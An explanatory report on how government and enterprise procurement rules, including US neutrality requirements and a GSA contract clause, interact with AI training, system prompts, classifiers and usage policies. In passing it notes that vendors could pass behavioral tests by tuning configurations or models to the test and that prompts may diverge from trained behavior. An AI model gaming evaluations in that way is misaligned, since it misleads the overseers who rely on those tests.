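# How Enterprise and Government Procurement Requirements Shape the Behavior of Frontier AI Models

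## How AI models get their behavior, and how large buyers purchase them

Governments, companies and schools buy access to artificial intelligence (AI) models much as they buy other software. They invite offers, sign a contract, and pay per user or by the amount of use. The most capable general-purpose models available at a given time are called frontier models. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Two frontier models given the same question can differ in tone, in which facts they present first, and in whether they answer at all. Buyers have begun to include conditions about these differences in their purchase terms.

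A procurement requirement is a condition that a buyer attaches to a purchase in a solicitation, contract or purchasing policy. Most concern price, security or delivery, but a newer kind concerns the model's answers. Since 2025, for example, US federal policy has called for ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy. Several layers, controlled by different parties, together produce each answer. Whether a requirement about answers changes a model, and for whom, depends on which layer it affects. The change may reach a single office or every user in the world.

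### Five layers behind one answer

Suppose a caseworker in a state benefits office asks a model to summarize the debate over work requirements for food assistance, under which some adults must work or train for a set number of hours to keep their benefits. Supporters and opponents disagree about the requirements' effects and about what to call the people they cover. The summary depends on the layers below. The times listed are approximate.

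| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Months, with a new model | A new training run |
| Post-training | The developer | Weeks to months | Staff, computing, side effects on other behavior |
| System prompt | The developer and the customer | Minutes | Close to nothing |
| Classifiers | The developer, or a customer or cloud host that adds its own | Days to weeks | Harmless requests blocked by mistake |
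| Usage policy | The developer, alone or in negotiation | A day to publish, months to negotiate | Lost customers, or weaker limits on use |

A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The collection includes statutes, economists' papers, news reports and campaign leaflets on the caseworker's subject, and the mix affects which terms and findings appear in the model's output. Frazier (2026) lists the choice of data and the model's architecture among the tools a laboratory uses to shape behavior. Customers cannot change this training in a finished model, but the developer can change it for the next model, at great expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. That sum covers serving customers as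 well as building new models.

Next, post-training teaches the model how to respond and when to refuse all or part of a request. At this stage the developer sets the default behavior, which is what the model does unless the customer or user gives instructions that change it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document describing the behavior they aim for.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version describes in detail how Claude should behave and what values it should have. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so Anthropic need not rely on human feedback alone.

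In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain, the D.C. Circuit described specific tasks that Anthropic has disabled, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and the broader training on Claude's constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits that broader training with giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The difference matters to a buyer because a contract can specify the limits of a disabled task, and a developer can change them. Character affects the caseworker's summary, a poem and a legal memo alike, so a developer who retrains it for one purpose may change how the model behaves in others.

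OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and testing, usually written up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI gives several reasons why released models fall short of it. Training lags behind new text and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. No training covers every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in an unfamiliar setting. Editing the document therefore does not immediately change the model, and buyers cannot rely on the document alone to know how the product behaves.

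OpenAI also lists what usually prompts an edit: public feedback, problems staff notice, changes in its behavior and safety policies, and new capabilities or products. Customers' contracts are not on the list. A contract could still lead to an edit through a policy change or a new product, and legal and global affairs staff are among those who comment on drafts.

### What operators and users may change

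The operator is the business or agency that takes a developer's model and deploys it for users such as the caseworker. It directs the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The benefits office might use the prompt to tell the model to keep answers under 300 words, cite the statute and use the department's own terms. The office can rewrite these instructions in minutes without training anything, and they apply only to its own deployment.

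How far such instructions can go is a matter of rank. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level prevails over a lower one:

- Root rules come from the document itself, and no message in a conversation can override them, including OpenAI's own. Most are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks, direct physical harm or lawbreaking.
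- System rules belong to OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the age of the user.
- Developer instructions come from the customer who builds on the model. OpenAI's "developer" is thus the operator, and not the company that trained the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines give way to context alone. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

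OpenAI's 2026 essay places truthfulness and objectivity at the user level, so only an explicit instruction, not a hint, can override them. If the benefits office instructs the model to present the department's official position, the summary should do so. The caseworker may ask for only one side's case unless the office has instructed otherwise, since its instructions outrank hers.

In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI has committed not to let customization override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with local law. It encourages administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same rule but does not require it. An agency or a company could therefore buy a model with neutral defaults and, within the usage policies, instruct it to be partisan. OpenAI defends the latitude it gives operators by arguing that those who restrict their users too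 much will do worse in an open market. Competition offers little protection to a caseworker who has to use the software her employer chose. OpenAI may also insert its own system messages, and customers who build on its models may not know that these exist or what they contain.

Anthropic's scheme is broadly similar. ConductAtlas' *Operator and User Softcoded Permission Hierarchy*, a third-party summary of the documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, describes outer bounds that Anthropic sets, default behaviors that operators can expand or restrict within those bounds, and further adjustments that users can make where operators permit them. Much of what a buyer might ask for (length, tone, official terminology, reticence on policy questions) falls within the bounds and requires no retraining. Only the developer can meet a request that falls outside them.

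### Controls outside the model

A classifier is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block them, whatever the model would do. The developer can adjust it without changing the model and can apply different settings to different customers. For example, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market research profile of the company, describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, but with different safeguards and with access only through trusted programs for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. A classifier should allow a summary of food assistance policy, but it might block a caseworker's question about a client who has threatened to poison a relative, even if the caseworker has good reasons for asking.

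The usage policy is the developer's contractual statement of what customers may use the model for. It does not itself change or block the model's answers. A developer enforces it by monitoring accounts and closing some of them, which costs money. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A developer can waive a term of the policy for one customer, but the waiver does not change the model. If post-training has taught the model to decline a task, it will still decline when the contract permits that task. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested.

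If the caseworker gets a slanted summary, or none at all, she can't tell from her screen which layer is responsible. The office's technician can correct a bad system prompt that afternoon, but fixing a skew in the training data may have to wait for the next model. Likewise, when answers become more balanced after a new contract, the developer may have retrained the model, or somebody may have added a paragraph to the system prompt.

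### From solicitation to termination

A public purchase usually begins with a solicitation, a document in which the buyer describes what it wants and how it will judge offers. Sellers respond, the buyer chooses, and the solicitation's requirements become clauses in the contract. Companies follow a similar but less formal process, often negotiating changes to the seller's standard agreement.

In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analyzed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77 percent of the provisions as standard boilerplate, which has little to do with AI. Transparency accounted for 5.3 percent, cybersecurity for 3.0 percent, and fairness and accountability for 2.4 percent. States also acquire AI without seeking it, when they renew a broader technology contract to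 which the vendor has added AI features. Some contracts last a decade or more, through many generations of models, so a clause tied to the behavior of one named model would soon refer to a model no longer on sale.

The seller supplies its own license, terms of service and usage policy. An order-of-precedence clause determines which document prevails when the contract documents conflict. In federal purchases of commercial products, the standard clause has long ranked the seller's license below the government's terms on payment, disputes and legal compliance. A buyer can go further and rank its AI clause above all the seller's documents, so that it overrides any conflicting prohibition in the usage policy. Precedence determines who is in breach of contract, but it does not remove a refusal that the developer has trained into the model.

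Many buyers have no contract with the model's developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud platforms, which Sacra notes lets companies buy it through existing purchasing relationships. Consulting firms also act as integrators, building a model into a larger system for a client. PwC, for example, includes Claude in its work for clients. The benefits office might have a contract with a reseller for an application that a second company wrote, running on a third company's cloud and using a fourth company's model. The reseller can promise neutral summaries without being able to retrain the model.

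Flow-down clauses address this problem by requiring a contractor to put the same duties into its subcontracts. These duties reach the developer, the only party able to change the model's training, if the drafters treat it as a subcontractor, but may not if they treat it as merely a supplier of a commercial product.

States also buy jointly through cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt without repeating the process. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, including bad ones. Joint buying may also give buyers more influence over developers, who have more reason to comply with a clause that twenty states have adopted than with one state's special request.

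Buyers can often end a contract before it expires. Federal contracts generally let the government terminate for cause after a breach, or for convenience, which requires no fault but obliges the government to pay for completed work and reasonable costs. Commercial customers of AI developers can often leave more easily. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their usage or terminate with little or no notice. The company has been steering them toward non-cancelable, multi-year contracts that offer lower rates in exchange for minimum spending. Even so, according to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue yet to be recognized at the end of September 2026, less than the $17 billion it took in during the preceding three months. A dissatisfied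 company can hurt a developer more by moving its work to a competitor than by suing over a contract term.

Unlike private buyers, the head of a federal agency can use a 2018 supply-chain security statute to bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The agency head must first determine in writing that the ban is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

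### The two offices behind federal purchasing

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the president's budget and issues memoranda that direct agencies in carrying out laws and executive orders, including in their purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA) handles much of the government's shared purchasing. It negotiates government-wide contracts that agencies can order from, and it drafts clauses for them. An OMB memorandum binds agencies, but its requirements reach a developer only after GSA or another agency writes them into a contract and the developer, or a reseller, signs it. OMB and GSA, along with the Department of Defense and NASA, also help write the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchases.

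GSA's position gives it more bargaining power than the size of its payments would suggest. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. A developer that accepts such a price clearly wants something other than that year's income.

### Who pays the developers

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings, 2026) reports significant growth in federal AI contracts. Any single total should be treated with caution, because agencies often buy AI as part of larger technology contracts and announced values tend to be ceilings that the government may never reach. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million each. If Anthropic had collected the full amount in the first nine months of 2026, it would have been 0.6 percent of the company's revenue for that period,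 which Sacra puts at $33.2 billion. State purchases are smaller. The Federation of American Scientists gives a median of about $1 million for a collection of more than 600 state contracts from 2023, which cover many kinds of AI systems.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Kahn attributes $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, about 80 percent, to enterprise customers who pay by usage. Sacra's figures for the first nine months are nearly the same, with 79 percent from usage fees and 21 percent from subscriptions. This split is by pricing and only loosely matches the split between businesses and consumers, since companies also buy subscriptions by the seat and individuals can pay for extra usage. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* gives a figure by customer type, with 80 percent from enterprise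 clients. None of these sources separates government from other large customers.

Revenue is also fairly concentrated. Sacra reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the nine months, though none exceeded 10 percent. About 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74 percent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million and about 250 spent at least $10 million. If revenue alone decided whose wishes shaped a model, those few hundred accounts would have much more influence than any state government.

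OpenAI's consumer business is much larger than Anthropic's. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, by Sacra's count, and EMARKETER expected 30 percent of US internet users to use it weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8 percent for Gemini and 5.4 percent for Claude. User counts do not measure shares of revenue, and even the two companies' published revenue is hard to compare. When a customer spends a dollar on their models through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the whole dollar and OpenAI books only its cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

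A government's dispute with a developer can also affect what other customers do. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its conflict with the Pentagon over permitted uses could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

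## When a buyer's requirement counts as an alignment target

An alignment target is a description of desired behavior that a developer trains a model to meet and tests it against. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known examples. A buyer can also describe desired behavior in a contract. That description becomes an alignment target only if a developer trains a model to meet it, which the contract's wording alone can't establish.

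### What an alignment target is, and what resembles it

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines an alignment target more strictly, as "a data structure that can be turned into an objective function". An objective function is the numerical score that a developer optimizes during training. By this definition, a paragraph of English is not yet a target, because someone still has to work out how to score answers against it.

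Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, divides the process of specifying a target into three stages. A developer starts with a high-level idea such as helpfulness, writes a detailed specification that outsiders can read and dispute, and then produces a trainable encoding, the material used in training. When Anthropic first trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless, it skipped the written specification. Crowd workers rated answers for the two qualities, and Anthropic used their ratings to build "preference models" that scored the assistant during training. Anthropic's constitution later served as the written specification.

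A contract clause can describe the idea of an alignment target, and a long clause might amount to a specification, but only the developer can encode the target for training. Two developers that sign the same clause on truthfulness may therefore train their models toward rather different things.

Usage policies and system prompts are not alignment targets because they don't change a model's training. A benchmark, or standard test, measures behavior and becomes part of a target only when the developer trains the model to raise its score. The model's character is the result of training, which may differ from the target the developer was aiming for.

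A buyer also learns little from a seller's assurance that its model is "aligned". Raschka points out in *What does it mean to align an LLM?* that the word is incomplete without an account of whose preferences the model follows and how it resolves conflicts between them. (An LLM is a large language model, the type of AI behind Claude, GPT and Gemini.) Juggins argues that the real power lies in the process that sets the target. At present AI companies mostly decide what they think is best, under some cultural and legal pressure, and a large customer adds commercial pressure.

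### Five kinds of requirement

Requirements differ in what they oblige the seller to do, and some could hardly affect training at all.

- Rights to use the model widen what the buyer may do with it. A January 2026 Pentagon memo calls for "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, according to the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.
- Duties to disclose oblige the seller to hand over information. In OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must ask for "model, system, and/or data cards", which summarize a model's training, risks and test results.
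- Duties to offer settings leave the choice of behavior to the buyer. An early 2026 draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), asked for "Government-configurable controls" to keep personal information out of the system.
- Duties about outputs concern the answers themselves. Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires that models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis.
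- Duties about training concern how the developer makes the model. Under the final GSA clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, contractors must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported.

A requirement's wording can make it look more or less like an alignment target than it is. GSA's draft barred systems from refusing requests on the basis of the seller's discretionary policies, which looks like a demand for a differently trained model. But the next sentence ruled out any requirement to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that training sets. Without retraining, any refusals that post-training had instilled would remain.

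The executive order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them, which reads like a rule about training. But it also directs OMB to let sellers be open about such judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a developer might comply by handing over a document.

### Four tests

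A requirement is a de facto alignment target, whether or not the developer's published documents mention it, when it meets four conditions:

1. It describes how the model should behave.
2. Someone measures that behavior.
3. Failure costs the seller something.
4. The developer changes its training because of the requirement.

The description has to be specific enough for a developer to act on. The final GSA clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content," but Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) that she did not know exactly what that phrase means.

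*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about which object they want to align. In its draft, GSA reserved the right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which means the model together with its system prompt and filters. A seller could therefore pass by adjusting the configuration without changing the model.

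GSA's draft also let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Two trade groups, ACT (2026) and BSA, objected. ACT asked for a fixed description of the benchmarks when the parties sign, and BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test without otherwise improving it, but it also leaves the developer without a precise target.

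The test is even weaker if the vendor does the measuring. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticizes OMB for relying on vendors' own evaluations.

The consequences of failing a requirement depend on the contract terms and whether anyone applies them. Under the final GSA clause, the government may suspend use of a model at any time. If it terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the affected order, according to Will. Hickok notes that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. On an order at that price, the cap would be about ten cents. Losing access to federal users would hurt more, but in March 2026 Hickok found that the administration had not penalized any vendor over the neutrality rules. It was expanding its use of Grok, despite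 a formal complaint from civil society groups that the model broke those rules.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a state health department requires its AI supplier to store all prompts and answers on servers within the state and delete them after 30 days. Auditors inspect the servers twice a year, and a violation ends the contract. The supplier may have to rent a new data center, which could cost more than a round of post-training. The rule still isn't an alignment target, because it governs what the supplier does with data, and the model gives the same answers whether or not the supplier complies.

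Suppose a state election office buys an assistant for its public website. The contract requires the assistant to give the best arguments on both sides of any ballot measure and never to recommend a vote. Each quarter the office submits 200 questions, half in supporters' words and half in opponents', and it withholds a tenth of the fee if more than ten answers fail. The rule describes behavior, the office measures that behavior, and the vendor loses money if too many answers break the rule.

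A buyer's requirement is an alignment target if the developer trains the model to meet it. If the supplier can meet the office's requirement for even-handed answers by adding a paragraph to the system prompt, the requirement only changes how the product is configured. But the prompt might work for short questions while the assistant still starts taking sides in long conversations. If the developer then adds examples of even-handed answers to the post-training of its next model, the requirement has become an alignment target, though it may not appear in any published specification.

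### Proving that a requirement changed the training

An outsider can check most of this by reading the contract and watching how the buyer enforces it. The developer's reasons for changing its training are much harder to find out, because several other causes can produce the same change at about the same time.

Public pressure can also change a model's behavior. Google's Gemini drew a conservative backlash when it generated historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders, among others. The 2025 executive order described a similar incident as a reason for its rules. If Google made its model more careful about history afterward, the backlash could explain both that change and the rules, without either having caused the other.

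Users' preferences and competition can have the same effect. People tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, so a company with customers on both sides of politics has a commercial reason to avoid offending either. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a test of political bias, and a company whose rival advertises balanced answers may want to offer them too, whether or not it has a federal contract.

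The developer may also have planned the change already. Because OpenAI's Model Spec describes some behavior that its models don't yet show, behavior that appears a month after a contract may come from a decision made before it. Sometimes existing products shape the requirements instead. Under the most common federal route, the government buys AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). A buyer on that route may require only what the leading products already do.

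Timing can be misleading evidence that a procurement requirement changed a model's behavior. A Brookings study gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025, refused to answer far more often than its predecessor. The release came two months after the executive order, but more than two months before OMB issued the guidance that told agencies what to put in their contracts. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have added safeguards, but they do not know why.

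Grok's answers on one of the quizzes had moved to the right since earlier testing. There is better evidence for the influence of Elon Musk, Grok's owner, than for Washington's, although a before-and-after comparison alone would again suggest Washington. In July 2025 Musk publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day's version answered differently. Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning, a form of post-training. But an overnight change would fit an edited system prompt at least as well, so it isn't certain which layer changed, even though the motive is clear.

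Dated records of training would help separate these causes. If a developer disclosed when it added particular training examples, researchers could compare models from before and after, using the same prompts and no system prompt. The final GSA clause creates a partial record by requiring contractors to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. But it doesn't require them to report retraining that makes a model more neutral.

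Internal documents, such as a training plan that cites the clause or an email explaining that a model had to pass an agency's test, could provide more direct evidence. Lawsuits and investigations sometimes make such documents public. GSA's draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with commercial frameworks or with rules from outside the federal government. Such disclosures would be good evidence about the influence of, for example, European regulation, but GSA did not ask the same question about its own requirements.

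Differences between versions sold to different buyers are a third source of evidence. If only the government's version changed, the contract is the most likely cause, though researchers would still have to rule out a new system prompt or classifier. If every version changed at once, the contract might still be the cause, because developers may want to avoid the expense of maintaining separate versions, but the cause could also be anything else that affects all customers. Hickok notes that the public cannot see what "government versions" vendors may have supplied, or the results of any government tests. For now, only developers and their government customers can make this comparison.

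### Governing AI through purchasing

If requirements do reach training, governments can influence AI models without passing a law. Whether they should is a separate dispute.

The executive order presents purchasing as a restrained alternative to regulation, on the grounds that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market but may be selective about what it buys for itself. Supporters of using purchasing more widely add that contracts are quick. The Federation of American Scientists calls contract language a "relatively low friction and politically viable tool" that needs no new AI legislation. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, treats OMB's earlier directives on AI as "intermediate instruments" that are needed to turn broad principles into procedures agencies can follow.

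A purchase requirement can also influence a weapon's design before anyone deploys it. Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) contrasts purchasing with the legal reviews of new weapons under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, which assess whether armed forces may lawfully use a weapon.

Some buyers' requirements are hard for AI developers to ignore. The Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology customer, and its conditions can become de facto rules beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). The Pentagon's award to Anthropic was small compared with the company's revenue, so money alone can't explain its influence.

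Tillipman calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A statute is durable and comes out of public deliberation, while an agreement between the government and one vendor binds only the parties, who can rewrite it. Her example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, which the parties negotiated over a few days. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on social media. OpenAI had not released the full text or said what type of contract it was, so outsiders could not tell which rules would govern a dispute.

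She also doubts that vendors can enforce such terms. When the two sides disagree about what a contract permits, the government acts first on its own interpretation. Under ordinary federal contracts, the vendor must usually keep performing while it pursues a claim. If it wins, it normally gets money, but only months or years later, after the use it objected to has taken place. The technical controls a vendor keeps over its model may protect its limits on use better than any contract wording.

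Daniel Castro similarly argues that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle policy on surveillance powers and autonomous weapons, according to ITIF's summary of his article *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). In the full article, published by Tech Policy Press, he warns that using emergency or supply-chain powers to make a company accept terms it has rejected would turn a purchasing disagreement into coercion.

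These objections apply most strongly to deals that the government negotiates with one vendor at a time. GSA developed its clause more publicly. The agency took two rounds of comments, including more than 75 comments over the summer of 2026, and made substantial changes. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the second draft pulled back from the first draft's license to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The final version's definition of protected government information closely follows Tillipman's own proposal. But GSA put the clause into effect before formal rulemaking and can rescind it without a vote in Congress.

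Public comment has not removed the risk of political misuse either. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor, though he thought it much less open to abuse than the earlier drafts.

Purchasing also requires staff who can judge what they are buying. Despite its enthusiasm, the Federation of American Scientists finds that the standard state process typically lacks the capacity to assess algorithmic risk. At the federal level, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an analysis of the Pentagon's AI strategy, reports that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the purchasing workforce just as the strategy requires it to exercise more discretion.

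## Ideological neutrality in US federal purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), it was the US government's first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI. The order allows federal agencies to procure only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance for agencies. OMB issued that guidance, memorandum M-26-04, after 141 days, on December 11, 2025.

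### The principles and the incidents behind them

Truth-seeking applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable sources are lacking or conflict.

The ideological neutrality requirement is two sentences long. One requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The other bars developers from intentionally encoding judgments that the user did not prompt and cannot readily see.

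The order's text in the Federal Register defines DEI broadly, to include both suppressing facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It does not distinguish explaining a concept from endorsing it. A model that summarizes a discrimination lawsuit may have to explain what the plaintiff means by unconscious bias, and truth-seeking would seem to require that explanation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke," he sent them to the conservative strategist Chris Rufo, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*.

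The order cites three incidents without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures are factually wrong, and the refusal treats similar requests unequally. The answer about misgendering is a moral judgment rather than a factual error, though most people would find it absurd.

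Two of the three incidents involve images, but the principles cover models that produce text. OMB asks agencies to apply its guidance to image tools only "where practicable". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes this gap.

The order attributes the altered portraits to training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. WCCB Charlotte reported that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who advised Trump, had called such results "100% intentional" and said that company staff write down social policies and encode them into the systems. That suspicion helps explain why the order bars judgments that developers encode intentionally. The ban does not cover an unintended slant that a model absorbs from its training data, though an agency might still say the model was not a "neutral" tool.

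OMB's memorandum reproduces the principles almost word for word, but it cuts "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" in the sentence about neutral tools. It also leaves out the definition of DEI and the three incidents. OMB gave no reason for the changes. A memorandum cannot amend an executive order, so the original wording still binds agency heads, but agencies base their contract clauses on the memorandum. The clause the Energy Department adopted in 2026, for example, doesn't mention DEI. A developer that signs it promises not to favor any ideology, and an official who objected only to left-wing slant would find less support in the text. But the deletion also removed the only example of a dogma, and neither document defines the word.

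### What agencies must ask for

The memorandum covers executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It applies to any language model they procure, however they plan to use or modify it. If the model is part of a larger software product, the agency must still ask how the developer built it and how it operates. OMB accepts that the two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, will not always matter equally, and it expects truth-seeking to be more relevant for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

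National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The exemption depends on the system rather than the department. Intelligence and weapons systems qualify, but a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about their pay does not. The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work.

Agencies do not have to apply the requirements to models they acquire under a free, open-source license, although they should check such models against the principles before using them. A free download has no seller to sign a contract clause, but a company that charged an agency to run the same model would presumably have to sign one.

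For everything in scope, agencies must request four things from the seller:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to send the seller feedback about answers that violate the principles.

An agency may request more information if its planned use requires it, which OMB suggests may be the case for public-facing models. It can ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, and any changes made by a reseller or to comply with foreign regulation. It can also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, including tests that use paired political prompts. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

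An agency that requests only the minimum information under the memorandum may never see any evidence about neutrality. Bias tests and system prompts are both optional, and Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) observe in *Prompt Governance?* that developers usually leave system prompts out of their model and system cards. The cards may contain a political evaluation, but the memorandum does not require one.

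Users can report violations through the seller's feedback channel or through a process that each agency's purchasing policy must set up for its own staff. Hickok criticizes OMB for sending complaints to the seller, which has an obvious conflict of interest. The agency process partly meets that objection, but OMB did not specify who should receive the reports or what should happen next, and it did not require anyone to publish them. A member of the public who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot may have only the seller to complain to, because the agency process is for staff.

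OMB also wants agencies to designate the disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment. That designation supports terminating a contract when a seller refuses to correct a violation, and it increases the seller's legal risk from a false disclosure. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and courts consider whether the falsehood was material. Crowell & Moring lists liability under the act among the risks for sellers, along with suspension and debarment. Because the memorandum treats the disclosure requirements as material, a misleading model card may put a seller at greater legal risk than a slanted answer would.

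New solicitations had to include the requirements from the day OMB issued its memorandum. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and no later than when they use an option to extend one. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no end date, so its principles could remain in force after the procedures for applying them expire.

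### Judgments the user asked for or can see

The ban on encoded judgments does not apply to those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Prompted judgments are the simple case. If an analyst asks for the best conservative case against a carbon tax, the developer has hidden nothing from her. "Readily accessible" is harder to interpret because it covers judgments that the user did not ask for but could find out about.

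A seller could argue, with some support from the order's disclosure option, that publishing its system prompt satisfies the exception. But the exception refers to the end user, and a seller could send its documents only to a contracting officer. A benefits caseworker using the model would then have no ready access to them.

Even a public system prompt contains only instructions, which the model may not follow. A developer could publish a prompt asking for balance for a model whose post-training favors one party. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers on system-level instructions and found conflicting claims about how well these instructions work. Their effects vary with the model, phrasing and conversation length. The memorandum does not require sellers to test whether a model follows its prompt or to keep a version history. The researchers warn of a "compliance illusion", in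 which a prompt's text matches the government's principle but the model's behavior does not.

A published system prompt can therefore satisfy the exception for a judgment written in the prompt, such as an instruction to use one side's terminology, but not for a judgment that comes from training. For a trained judgment, a seller would need to publish something closer to the model's behavior, such as a specification that states the preference or a test that measures it.

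The ban on hidden ideological judgments does not apply to a model that its seller has trained to argue from a progressive standpoint if a notice on every screen says so, because the judgments are then plainly accessible to users. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, told reporters that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only requires disclosure, according to WCCB Charlotte. Crowell & Moring similarly notes that OMB's guidance does not prohibit any particular model.

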